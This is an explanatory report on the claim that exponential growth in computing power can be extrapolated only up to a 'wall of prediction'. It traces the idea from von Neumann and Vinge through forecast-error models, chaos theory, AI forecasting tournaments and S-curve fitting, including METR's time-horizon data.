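# The "Wall of Prediction" in Extrapolating Exponential Growth in Computing Power

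## What the claim says and where it came from

The "wall of prediction" is the claim that people can extrapolate the exponential growth of computing power only up to some point in the future, and that forecasts beyond that point are worthless. The claim is puzzling because steady curves are among the easiest things to extrapolate, and computing power has grown along an unusually steady one for decades. Yet some people who trusted this curve to date coming events concluded that nobody could foresee what lay beyond those dates. The best-known statement of this conclusion is in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

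"Wall of prediction" is not an established term. Vinge wrote of an opaque wall, and the researcher Anders Sandberg wrote of a "prediction horizon". Both phrases refer to the same supposed limit, which this report calls "the wall".

### Exponential growth and extrapolation

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time in which it doubles, its doubling time, then never changes. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years, its size after t years is

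N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Take a chip with one million transistors, the microscopic switches that carry out its calculations, and a doubling time of two years.

| Years from now | Doublings | Transistors on the chip | The same number as a power of ten |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 1 million | 10^6.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 32 million | 10^7.5 |
| 20 | 10 | about 1 billion | 10^9.0 |
| 40 | 20 | about 1 trillion | 10^12.0 |

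A logarithmic scale plots the exponent in the last column instead of the number itself. The exponent rises by 1.5 every decade, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Extrapolation means extending a pattern in past data into years that have no data yet. A straight line can be extended with a ruler, but doing so assumes that the doubling time will stay the same.

An exponential curve has the same percentage growth rate at every point. On an ordinary scale it looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upward, but the apparent bend moves when the range of years on the plot changes. The curve alone therefore gives no reason to expect forecasting to fail at a particular date. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) illustrates this with a savings account that earns 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a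 "wealth explosion". The post puts the growth of computing power, which is also exponential, at a much faster 60% a year over several decades, or a doubling about every eighteen months.

The usual evidence for steady growth is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes what chip makers have achieved, and no law of physics guarantees that the trend will continue. People also use the name loosely for any exponential growth in computing. In an article critical of singularity forecasts, West Texas A&M University (2013) accepts that the doubling had held for forty years and that raw computing power had grown with it, but rejects extending this pattern to technology as a whole. Compute, meaning the amount of calculation available or used, can double on schedule without similar growth in medicine or transport.

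### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's wall

The idea that prediction fails at certain points is older than the electronic computer. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* says that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points", using examples that did not involve growth. At one such point, a rock loosened by frost sits balanced on a mountainside. An imperceptible nudge decides which valley the rock ends up in, so prediction, in Maxwell's phrase, "becomes impossible".

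The idea goes back to John von Neumann, a mathematician whose work helped shape the modern computer. In May 1958, a year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam published a memoir, *John von Neumann*, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

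Ulam was paraphrasing, so the remark survives only second-hand, and later readers have read too much into it. It is about what can continue, not what anyone can know in advance, and it does not mention computers. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. One sentence is not enough to tell whether either man had that sense in mind.

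In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled that he began using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He understood von Neumann to mean that progress would make the situation unknowable, and he agreed but differed on the cause. He thought the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human being, after which "the creative impetus would not be from us".

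Vinge first put the idea into print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he calls it his "first in-print fling" at the subject. He argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He concluded that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The war interrupts progress, so Vinge's wall depends on progress continuing.

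The black hole was a well-chosen image, though it combines two different limits. The Long Now Foundation explains that the event horizon of a black hole is the region where light disappears from the rest of the universe, and the singularity is the anomaly at the centre, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, "our ability to predict the future would break down". The horizon limits what an outsider can see, while at the singularity the theory itself stops working. Vinge took the word "singularity", but much of what he described resembles the event horizon. Later writers accordingly use "event horizon thesis" for the claim that people cannot predict a world shaped by superhuman minds.

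Vinge described the wall itself ten years after the *Omni* piece, in an essay he presented at a March 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He suggested that writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, had perhaps been the first to feel the effect, because their trade is to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set their most extreme fantasies millions of years ahead, but now, he wrote, "their most diligent extrapolations resulted in the unknowable" in the near future. Even empires confined to the planets of one solar system seemed to belong to a posthuman age.

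This is rather weak evidence about forecasting, because it reports how a group of novelists felt about their work. Novelists need characters with motives and a world that readers can follow, and forecasters don't. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry lists ways that writers have got round the difficulty. Some set the transition well before the story opens or end the story before it happens. Others tell the story through a character who has stayed recognisably human. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge himself had people skip the period in suspended time. These techniques all solve a problem of depiction. A forecaster estimating how many calculations a dollar will buy in twenty years does not face that problem, or at least not in the same form.

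### How Vinge gets from a steady curve to the unknowable

The argument in Vinge's 1993 essay starts with extrapolation. Vinge observed that progress in computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for a few decades. If it stayed on that curve, hardware would at some point match the human brain.

When that would happen depends on how powerful the brain is, and the experts he cited disagreed widely about this. At a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling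 every two years, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or about 20 years, and a factor of ten billion takes 33 doublings, or about 66 years. Both figures assume the same growth rate, so the difference between them comes from uncertainty about the brain's power.

Vinge thought that matching the brain's hardware would not be enough. The software would probably take many false starts, so he expected thinking machines only after hardware had gone well past the brain's level. But he had little doubt that once people could build a mind equal to their own, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. For this he relied on the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses every human at intellectual activities could therefore design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would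 follow.

Vinge added an argument about speed. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which works by trial and error on living creatures. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that could do this even faster would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the animal past. He expected such greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, specifically between 2005 and 2030. He said he had "only analogies" for what the world would look like a month or two after it arrived.

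Vinge uses the extrapolation only to estimate roughly when an event will occur. His claim that what follows is unknowable rests on a different premise, about who will be doing the inventing after that event, and has little to do with the size of the numbers. When he discusses von Neumann, he writes that without superhuman intelligence, further progress would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That future might be bewildering, but it would not be a singularity in Vinge's terms.

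Vinge's account of how he might be wrong also ties the wall to continued growth in computing power. If the brain turned out to be vastly more powerful than most people assumed, or if the philosophical arguments against thinking machines were sound, hardware curves would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. The result might look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. The curve would fail and the wall would never appear. This partly explains why the forecasters trusted the curve yet despaired of predicting the future. A trend that holds normally makes prediction easier, but on Vinge's premises, a trend that holds for long enough brings about the thing that defeats prediction.

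The argument's weakest premise is the one about minds. A reader can accept every step up to the arrival of a superhuman intelligence and still ask why that would make everything unforeseeable rather than just some things.

### Sandberg's three meanings

By the late 1990s people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Sandberg, who worried that talk of the unknowable tends to shut down inquiry, distinguished three of them, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in 1998. The Transcension is a change in humanity, in which people augment their minds or upload them to computers and become something that nobody today can comprehend. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress, following a long S-shaped curve, stops accelerating and begins to slow. The third is "the Wall, or Prediction Horizon", the date after which people of the present can predict or understand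 little of what is happening because it has become too strange.

The Transcension and the Inflexion Point are events in the world, whereas the Wall is a limit on what observers can foresee, and its position depends on what they know and how well they reason. The three are easily confused. *The Singularity*, on Sandberg's own Transhuman Page, gave the usual meaning as a time when change is too fast for anyone to imagine the outcome from the present "and when humanity will become posthumanity", which combines the Wall with the Transcension. It then gave a second definition, from the FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, as the time when technological development is fastest. This second definition describes the Inflexion Point, which can occur whether or not anyone can see past it.

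Sandberg returned to the subject a decade later at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, the inflexion point and "infinite progress", in which the rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time. He noted that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible, but that the word "singularity" had led critics to assume everybody meant it and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He found three major groupings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Only the prediction horizon was also among the three ideas in the 1998 division.

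In Sandberg's definition of a prediction horizon, "rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence" makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience. These two causes are quite different. Change could be too fast to forecast even if ordinary people produced all of it, whereas a superhuman mind might be hard to predict however slowly it worked. The paper reviews mathematical models of growth, several in detail, but does not include the prediction horizon among the meanings it sets out to model. Equations for how far ahead anyone can forecast are harder to find in this literature than equations for how fast technology grows.

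### Four possible causes and two questions

A wall could have at least four separate causes, and an argument for one of them is no argument for the others.

- **Growing error.** A small mistake about the growth rate compounds with every further year, until the forecast misses by more than its tolerance, the largest error at which it is still useful for its purpose.
- **An unseen slowdown.** What looks like exponential growth may be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling that the early data do not reveal.
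- **Finite-date divergence.** Growth may be faster than exponential and follow a formula that reaches infinity at a definite date, beyond which the formula has no meaningful values to offer.
- **Unanticipated discoveries or minds.** The future may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet, or on minds more capable than the forecaster's, and a record of past computing power contains neither.

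Each version of the claim needs a definition of what becomes unpredictable: the amount of compute, the uses people find for it, or the society that results. An unforeseen slowdown upsets forecasts of the amount. Vinge's argument doesn't challenge those forecasts, at least up to the transition, but it casts doubt on forecasts of nearly everything else.

The other is how far ahead the limit lies, meaning the most years ahead that a forecast is still worth having. The causes set different kinds of limit, as well as different numbers of years. Growing error sets the limit a certain number of years ahead of the forecaster, so it moves forward as time passes and new data come in. A formula that diverges sets it at a fixed date, which gets closer every year. Vinge tied his limit to an event, and could give only a range of years for it.

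## How forecast error grows with distance

Growing error is the easiest of the four causes to measure. A researcher can run a hindcast, which means extending the trend from a past year using only the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran thousands of hindcasts on 53 technologies, including transistors, memory chips and hard disks. They also derived a formula for how large the error should be at any distance, which they could check against the hindcast errors.

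The data are costs, which fall as computing improves. If the cost of a calculation drops by the same percentage every year, the number of calculations a dollar buys grows exponentially. A forecast that is off by a factor of five on the cost of a calculation is off by the same factor on the number of calculations per dollar.

### A trend with random shocks

The model works with the logarithm of the cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, Farmer and Lafond assume that

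y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

The drift, μ, is the average change per year. The shock, n_t, is a random number drawn each year from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation K, so K measures the yearly noise. If K is 0.2, the cost in a typical year is roughly 20% above or below the level drift alone would give. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift.

Most earlier work fitted a straight line through the logarithms and treated every departure from the line as temporary. If so, a bad year doesn't affect later years, and a forecaster who knew the slope exactly would be as accurate at fifty years as at one. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock shifts all later values. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short distances.

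Nobody knows the true drift. The forecaster estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes, then adds τ times that estimate to the latest value to get a forecast for τ years ahead. The error has two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next τ shocks

Each future shock has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of K². If the shocks are independent, their variances add, giving a total of K²τ at distance τ. Good years partly cancel bad ones, so the typical size of this part of the forecast error grows only with the square root of the distance, doubling when the distance quadruples.

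A misjudged drift never cancels. The average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in every year of the forecast. After τ years the mistake is τ times as large, so its variance is K²τ²/m. Adding the two parts gives

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and misjudged drift contribute equally to forecast variance when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the number of yearly changes in the record, m. With twenty yearly changes, shocks contribute twice as much variance as misjudged drift in a ten-year forecast. In a fifty-year forecast, misjudged drift contributes two and a half times as much as shocks. A longer record reduces the variance from misjudged drift but not from future shocks.

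*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) extends the same formula to experience curves, which relate cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to time. Those forecasts take future production as known. Predicting when a technology will reach a given cost therefore requires forecasting production as well, which adds another source of error.

### What the hindcasts found

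Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically detectable rate. Most were chemicals, and the rest included energy sources, computer hardware, household goods and DNA sequencing. They made 6,391 forecasts, starting from every possible past year for each technology and looking up to twenty years ahead. Each forecast used a drift estimated from only five yearly changes. Costs are much noisier for some technologies than for others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the noise estimated for that technology at that time. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors of all the technologies should grow along a single curve.

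The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so good and bad years cancel out less than they would if shocks were independent. They allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the observed ones at almost every distance up to twenty years.

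That value of θ needs some caution, because they chose it to fit the same errors it is then used to explain. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected as too low. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified, since most of the series are very short. Still, a single adjustable number had to fit the errors at twenty distances, and it could easily have failed. The correction also makes the errors larger without much changing how they grow with distance.

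Forecasts improved as the researchers used more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, by about as much as the model predicts for a stable drift. If the drifts had kept changing, old data would have become misleading. At the longest distances, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant at eleven years or less, and few of the series are long enough to test it beyond that.

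The choice of technologies probably makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is. The researchers used the whole record to decide which technologies had improved, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped thirteen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute a dollar buys has doubled every 1.5 years, that the yearly noise K is 0.2, and that the forecaster has twenty yearly changes to learn from. For a forecast ten years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/20, or 15. Multiplying its square root, 3.87, by K gives a standard deviation of 0.77 on the logarithmic scale. A 95% range extends 2.09 standard deviations each way, slightly more than the usual 1.96 because K is also estimated. That comes to 1.62, and e^1.62 is about 5, so the true value should lie within a factor of 5 of the central forecast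 95% of the time.

If computing power doubles every 1.5 years, its natural logarithm rises by 0.46 a year, so an error of 1.62 in the logarithm means that a given level of compute arrives about 3.5 years earlier or later than forecast.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of growth | 95% range, either way | Growth at the two ends of the range | Years early or late |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 10 | 100 times | factor of 5 | 20 to 500 times | 3.5 |
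| 20 | 10,000 times | factor of 14 | 700 to 150,000 times | 6 |
| 50 | 10 billion times | factor of 250 | 40 million to 2.7 trillion times | 12 |

At fifty years, an error of a factor of 250 in either direction makes the forecast useless for specifying a machine, but even the bottom of the range is growth of 40 million times. The forecaster can say with some confidence that computing will be vastly cheaper, and can place the date it will pass a given level within a span of roughly 25 years. As a share of the forecast distance, the error in years falls from 35% at ten years to 24% at fifty.

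The example understates the likely error. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for correlated shocks, the three factors rise to about 9, 36 and 1,900, and the timing errors to about 5, 8 and 16 years. Real hardware has also been noisier than the example assumes. They measured K at 0.24 for transistor costs and 0.38 for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. With K at 0.38, the ten-year range would be a factor of about 22 even without the correction.

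They found that technologies that improve faster are generally noisier. For transistors, a typical yearly shock equals about half a year of progress. Solar panels have a smaller K, 0.15, but they improve so much more slowly that a typical shock equals a year and a half of progress. With equally long records, a forecaster would therefore predict the cost of a transistor less accurately than the cost of a solar panel, but would more accurately predict when transistors will reach a given improvement.

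### A wall needs a tolerance

Every additional year widens the range a little more, but the formula contains no distance at which forecasting stops working. A limit appears only when someone chooses the largest acceptable error and calculates when the range will exceed it. In the example, before the correction for correlated shocks, this gives the following limits.

| Tolerance, either way | Longest useful forecast |
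|--|--|
| factor of 2 | about 2.5 years |
| factor of 10 | about 17 years |
| factor of 100 | about 40 years |
| factor of 1,000 | about 64 years |

Every row assumes the same technology and data. Compute grows tenfold in about five years at this rate, so a planner who needs to know a date to within five years has the same limit as one who needs accuracy within a factor of 10, about 17 years. A company ordering equipment might need accuracy within a factor of 2 and could plan less than three years ahead. Better knowledge would extend these limits, but only so far. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the limit for a factor of 10 would rise from 17 years to about 30, and future shocks would be the only remaining source of error.

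A forecast too far ahead to meet its error tolerance can still be informative if it includes the range of likely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. An energy planner could have used that estimate even though it gave little information about the exact price in 2030.

The model assumes that the drift stays the same, so its ranges do not allow for a lasting change of trend, such as an S-curve approaching its ceiling. Farmer and Lafond point out that their historical data contain several clear breaks in trend, so the errors measured in the hindcasts already include the effects of such breaks. They judge that these breaks were not large or common enough to prevent forecasting.

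That is good evidence for a typical technology over twenty years. It is weaker evidence about one particular technology near a physical limit, because an average over 53 cases can look good even if a few of the forecasts were poor. Farmer and Lafond also note that if the drift varies, the squared error can grow faster than the square of the distance. The fifty-year row of the worked example is therefore the least reliable. When Farmer and Lafond extended the hindcasts to as much as 73 years, the results barely changed, but very few series are that long.

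### Systems in which small errors explode

Some systems have a much stricter limit on how far ahead they can be predicted. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, exact laws determine what happens next, but two nearly identical starting states soon lead to completely different outcomes. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase "horizon of predictability" to the mathematician James Lighthill in 1986. He used it for how long predictions stay within a prescribed accuracy, and he apologised that his profession had led the public to believe Newton's laws made such systems predictable.

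Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the field, give the standard formula. Let δ be the error in measuring the starting state and Δ the tolerance. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which small errors grow, so that after a time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast fails when this reaches Δ, which happens at

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The measurement error δ appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 changes ln(Δ/δ) to ln(1000Δ/δ), which equals ln(Δ/δ) + ln 1000. This extends the forecast horizon by about 6.9/λ, whatever its original length. If errors double every day, each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about ten days.

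Angelidis and colleagues show this with the logistic map, a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so every extra decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 steps to the forecast horizon. Ten digits give a horizon of about 33 steps, and a hundred digits give about 332.

The error from misjudging an exponential trend grows exponentially on a linear scale, as error does in a chaotic system. A chaotic system usually moves within fixed bounds, so the error soon becomes as large as those bounds and the forecast is no better than a guess from past averages. With an exponential trend, the forecast quantity also grows exponentially, and in the worked example it grows much faster than the error.

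The two also respond differently to better information. If misjudged drift were the only source of error, the horizon would equal the tolerance (on the logarithmic scale) divided by the yearly error in the drift, so a thousandfold better estimate would extend the horizon a thousandfold. In practice, future shocks limit the horizon long before that, although their effect accumulates slowly.

The hindcasts indicate that technology costs behave like trends rather than chaotic systems. Over twenty years, the squared error in the logarithm of cost grew roughly as τ + τ²/m, with no sign of the exponential growth that defines chaos. The formula for T is therefore of little use for estimating how far ahead anyone can forecast the price of computing. It may be more useful for events that depend on particular people and accidents. The formula is a simplification even for chaotic systems. Boffetta and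 colleagues warn that it strictly applies to tiny errors followed over very long times, and that systems with many interacting scales, such as turbulent fluids, need other measures.

### Would more computing see further?

In the AI conference paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), the computer scientist Curry Guinn starts from the premise that intelligence is mainly for predicting the future and planning around it. He grants that computing power may keep growing exponentially, but argues that foresight would grow only linearly, so machines with millions of times our computing power might predict only slightly better than we do.

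Guinn's main experiment uses a rule as simple as the logistic map. Each second, a number x becomes x² − 1.9. He started the calculation with an error of one ten-billionth, equivalent to measuring a position in metres to within about the width of an atom. The prediction was off by more than 50% after 49 seconds. A starting value a million times more accurate extended this to 74 seconds. With a starting error the size of the Planck length, below which he says no measurement is possible, the horizon was only 3.14 times the original. These results fit the formula for T. Gaining 25 seconds from a millionfold improvement in accuracy implies that λ is about 0.55 per second, which gives a horizon of a little over 150 seconds at the Planck length, as he found. In a version of the three-body problem, in which three objects move under one another's gravity, the same gain in precision extended the horizon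 from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

Guinn's other experiment concerns planning, where the number of possible futures grows exponentially with each step ahead. He had the chess program Stockfish choose moves in 100 half-finished games while limiting how many positions it could examine. It was no more likely to choose one of the best moves after examining 2³⁰ positions (about a billion) than after examining 2²³ (about eight million). Guinn identified the best moves using a still longer search by Stockfish itself, so the test shows diminishing returns from running one method for longer but cannot show what a better method would find. He acknowledges that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, had beaten Stockfish heavily.

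The mathematics in the argument is sound, but it does not fully support the conclusion "only slightly better than people". The experiment with x² − 1.9 varies the precision of a measurement, not computing power. More computing power can improve a forecast even without more precise measurements, for example through a better model of the system or a more thorough reading of the evidence.

Guinn's main real-world case was the weather. He cited research that capped local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however much data was collected. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, have since challenged that kind of limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They searched for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020. With these, the average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts retained some skill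 beyond thirty days.

This doesn't make thirty-day forecasts possible yet. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether a forecaster could find such starting conditions in real time. In a different weather model, the same conditions reduced errors by at most 21%, so part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. But the result suggests that the practical limit may be further from the theoretical one than researchers had assumed.

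How close people already are to the limits of prediction matters more than whether those limits exist. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a preprint first written in 2016, accepts that prediction has real limits but points out that humans may be far from them. One piece of evidence is that "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, were about as accurate 300 days ahead as other participants were at 100 days. Skill alone seems to have tripled their range, without exponentially more computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people can already predict nearly as far ahead as any mind can.

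### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Tournaments now provide a partial test of Guinn's conclusion, because AI systems enter them alongside people. They usually use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects early published results from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In those results, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the best language model scored 0.122, even though the model could see the forecasts of a human crowd.

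In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that AI models did not yet match its professional forecasters and projected that they might overtake them by the middle of 2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the professionals had won every comparison up to then. Some of the bots' high rankings may also have been less impressive than they seemed. One Metaculus bot came 33rd out of 1,130 in the platform's Spring 2026 Cup, but only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was 33rd among those too.

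In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, had cautioned in August that high placings in such tournaments are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

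These results are evidence against the idea that forecasting requires something machines lack. They are less informative about Guinn's claim, because matching the best people is equally compatible with a limit just above their level and with no limit nearby. General progress in AI seems to carry over into forecasting. After a 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered more than the software developers had built around it. But the gap on ForecastBench had been about a fifth of the models' score, and companies spent enormous sums on larger models while it closed, which is at least consistent with diminishing returns. A proper test would compare models trained with different amounts of compute on questions at several distances, and measure how much further ahead each increase in compute lets them forecast.

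The tournaments also cover very short distances. According to Metaculus, the 297 scored questions in the Spring 2026 bot tournament concerned events that would be settled between January and May, so every forecast looked less than five months ahead. Distance matters even at this scale. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tracked the accuracy of language models and prediction markets down to the last three hours before an event, and both generally improved as the event approached. At such distances, finding and reading the latest information quickly is a large part of the skill. According to Telling the Future, this is the machines' main advantage, since a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. That advantage may shrink for questions about 2050, because most of the relevant information does not exist yet.

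It is also uncertain whether the skill extends to other kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if some other event happened. Long-range forecasts about technology contain many such conditions.

AI systems will answer questions about distant years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a commercial AI forecaster how likely it was that the US rate of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system searched the web for five minutes and gave a probability of 7%. Nobody can score a forecast like that for many years, and even then a single outcome would be little evidence of whether 7% was a good estimate.

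## Why a coming slowdown cannot be read from the curve

Farmer and Lafond's error ranges do not allow for an S-curve approaching its ceiling. Exponential growth in anything physical must eventually slow, but the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about how high the ceiling is.

### Two curves with the same beginning

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, comes from a small change to exponential growth. Instead of staying constant at r, the percentage growth rate of a quantity N falls as N approaches a ceiling, M:

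growth rate = r × (1 − N/M)

At 1% of the ceiling the growth rate is still 99% of r. At 10% of the ceiling it is 90% of r, and at half the ceiling it is half of r. If N starts at 1, its size at time t is

N(t) = M / (1 + (M − 1)e^(−rt))

While N is tiny compared with M, the ceiling has almost no effect on growth. The table compares two logistic curves with the same r but very different ceilings, assuming the pure exponential doubles every two years.

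| Years | Pure exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.6 | 5 | 4.81 | 5.00 |
| 6.6 | 10 | 9.17 | 9.99 |
| 13.3 | 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 19.9 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |
| 26.6 | 10,000 | 99 | 5,000 |

The two S-curves differ by about 4% when the exponential reaches 5, after 4.6 years, and tenfold when it reaches 1,000. With yearly shocks of about 20%, as in the earlier worked example, the noise accumulated over those 4.6 years would typically be about 40%, which easily hides the 4% gap. The gap becomes as large as the typical accumulated noise only after about 13 years, when the lower curve is already halfway to its ceiling.

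A forecaster who could learn the ceiling from a source other than the curve, even very roughly, could date the slowdown fairly well. One ceiling in the table is a hundred times higher than the other, but the higher curve reaches its halfway point only 13 years later. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling delays that point by 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years at this rate.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

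Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker tested how well a fitted S-curve recovers the true ceiling. They generated artificial data from known S-curves, added errors, and ran about 35,000 fits. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb based on the results. If the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

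That result is useful, but at half the range the percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its original value. A forecaster can therefore use the rule to predict where a slowdown will end only once it is well under way. The rule also assumes that the data follow a logistic curve, as the artificial data were constructed to do.

S-curves fitted too early tend to put the ceiling too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. He tries to compensate by running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

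Epidemics offer a quicker test than technologies because their curves rise and bend within months. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied S-curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. The fits did not detect turning points until 5 to 10 days after they had passed. The last turning point was on 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave a final total of about 223 cases, and data up to 29 May gave 271, after which the estimate settled near 249. The early estimates were not far off, but they used data from after the turn.

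*Can the turning point and end of an expanding epidemic be precisely forecast?* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studies the first COVID-19 wave in Spain using a model in which a lockdown removes some people from circulation. In the model, a strong lockdown makes the number of infected people peak and fall, while a weaker one only slows the exponential growth. The curve bends in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the bend alone whether infections will peak.

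The model, fitted to data up to 29 March 2020, matched the past well, but both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth remained plausible, with a 26% chance of a peak. The peak came around 18 April. That does not make 26% a bad forecast, because the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with artificial data that contained no errors, and the possible futures still varied widely. Three exact points are mathematically enough to determine a logistic curve, but their fit allowed for an unknown amount of noise, as any fit to real data must. Small changes in the estimated parameters then led to very different futures. The obstacle is therefore statistical, because realistic fits cannot extract the information needed to predict a slowdown in time. Nobody has shown that this information is absent from perfect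 data.

### A disputed turning point in AI progress

The same difficulty has appeared in measurements of AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. It then estimates each model's task time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In 2025 METR reported that this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. It also fitted an S-curve to the data and found a turning point far in the future.

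Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's updated data for 15 leading models and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Their result differs from METR's exponential trend partly because the two fits use different scales. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models far more influence because their horizons are the longest. They present their curve as a demonstration that exponential forecasts are fragile, and accept that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. METR has also said that its data cannot predict a plateau.

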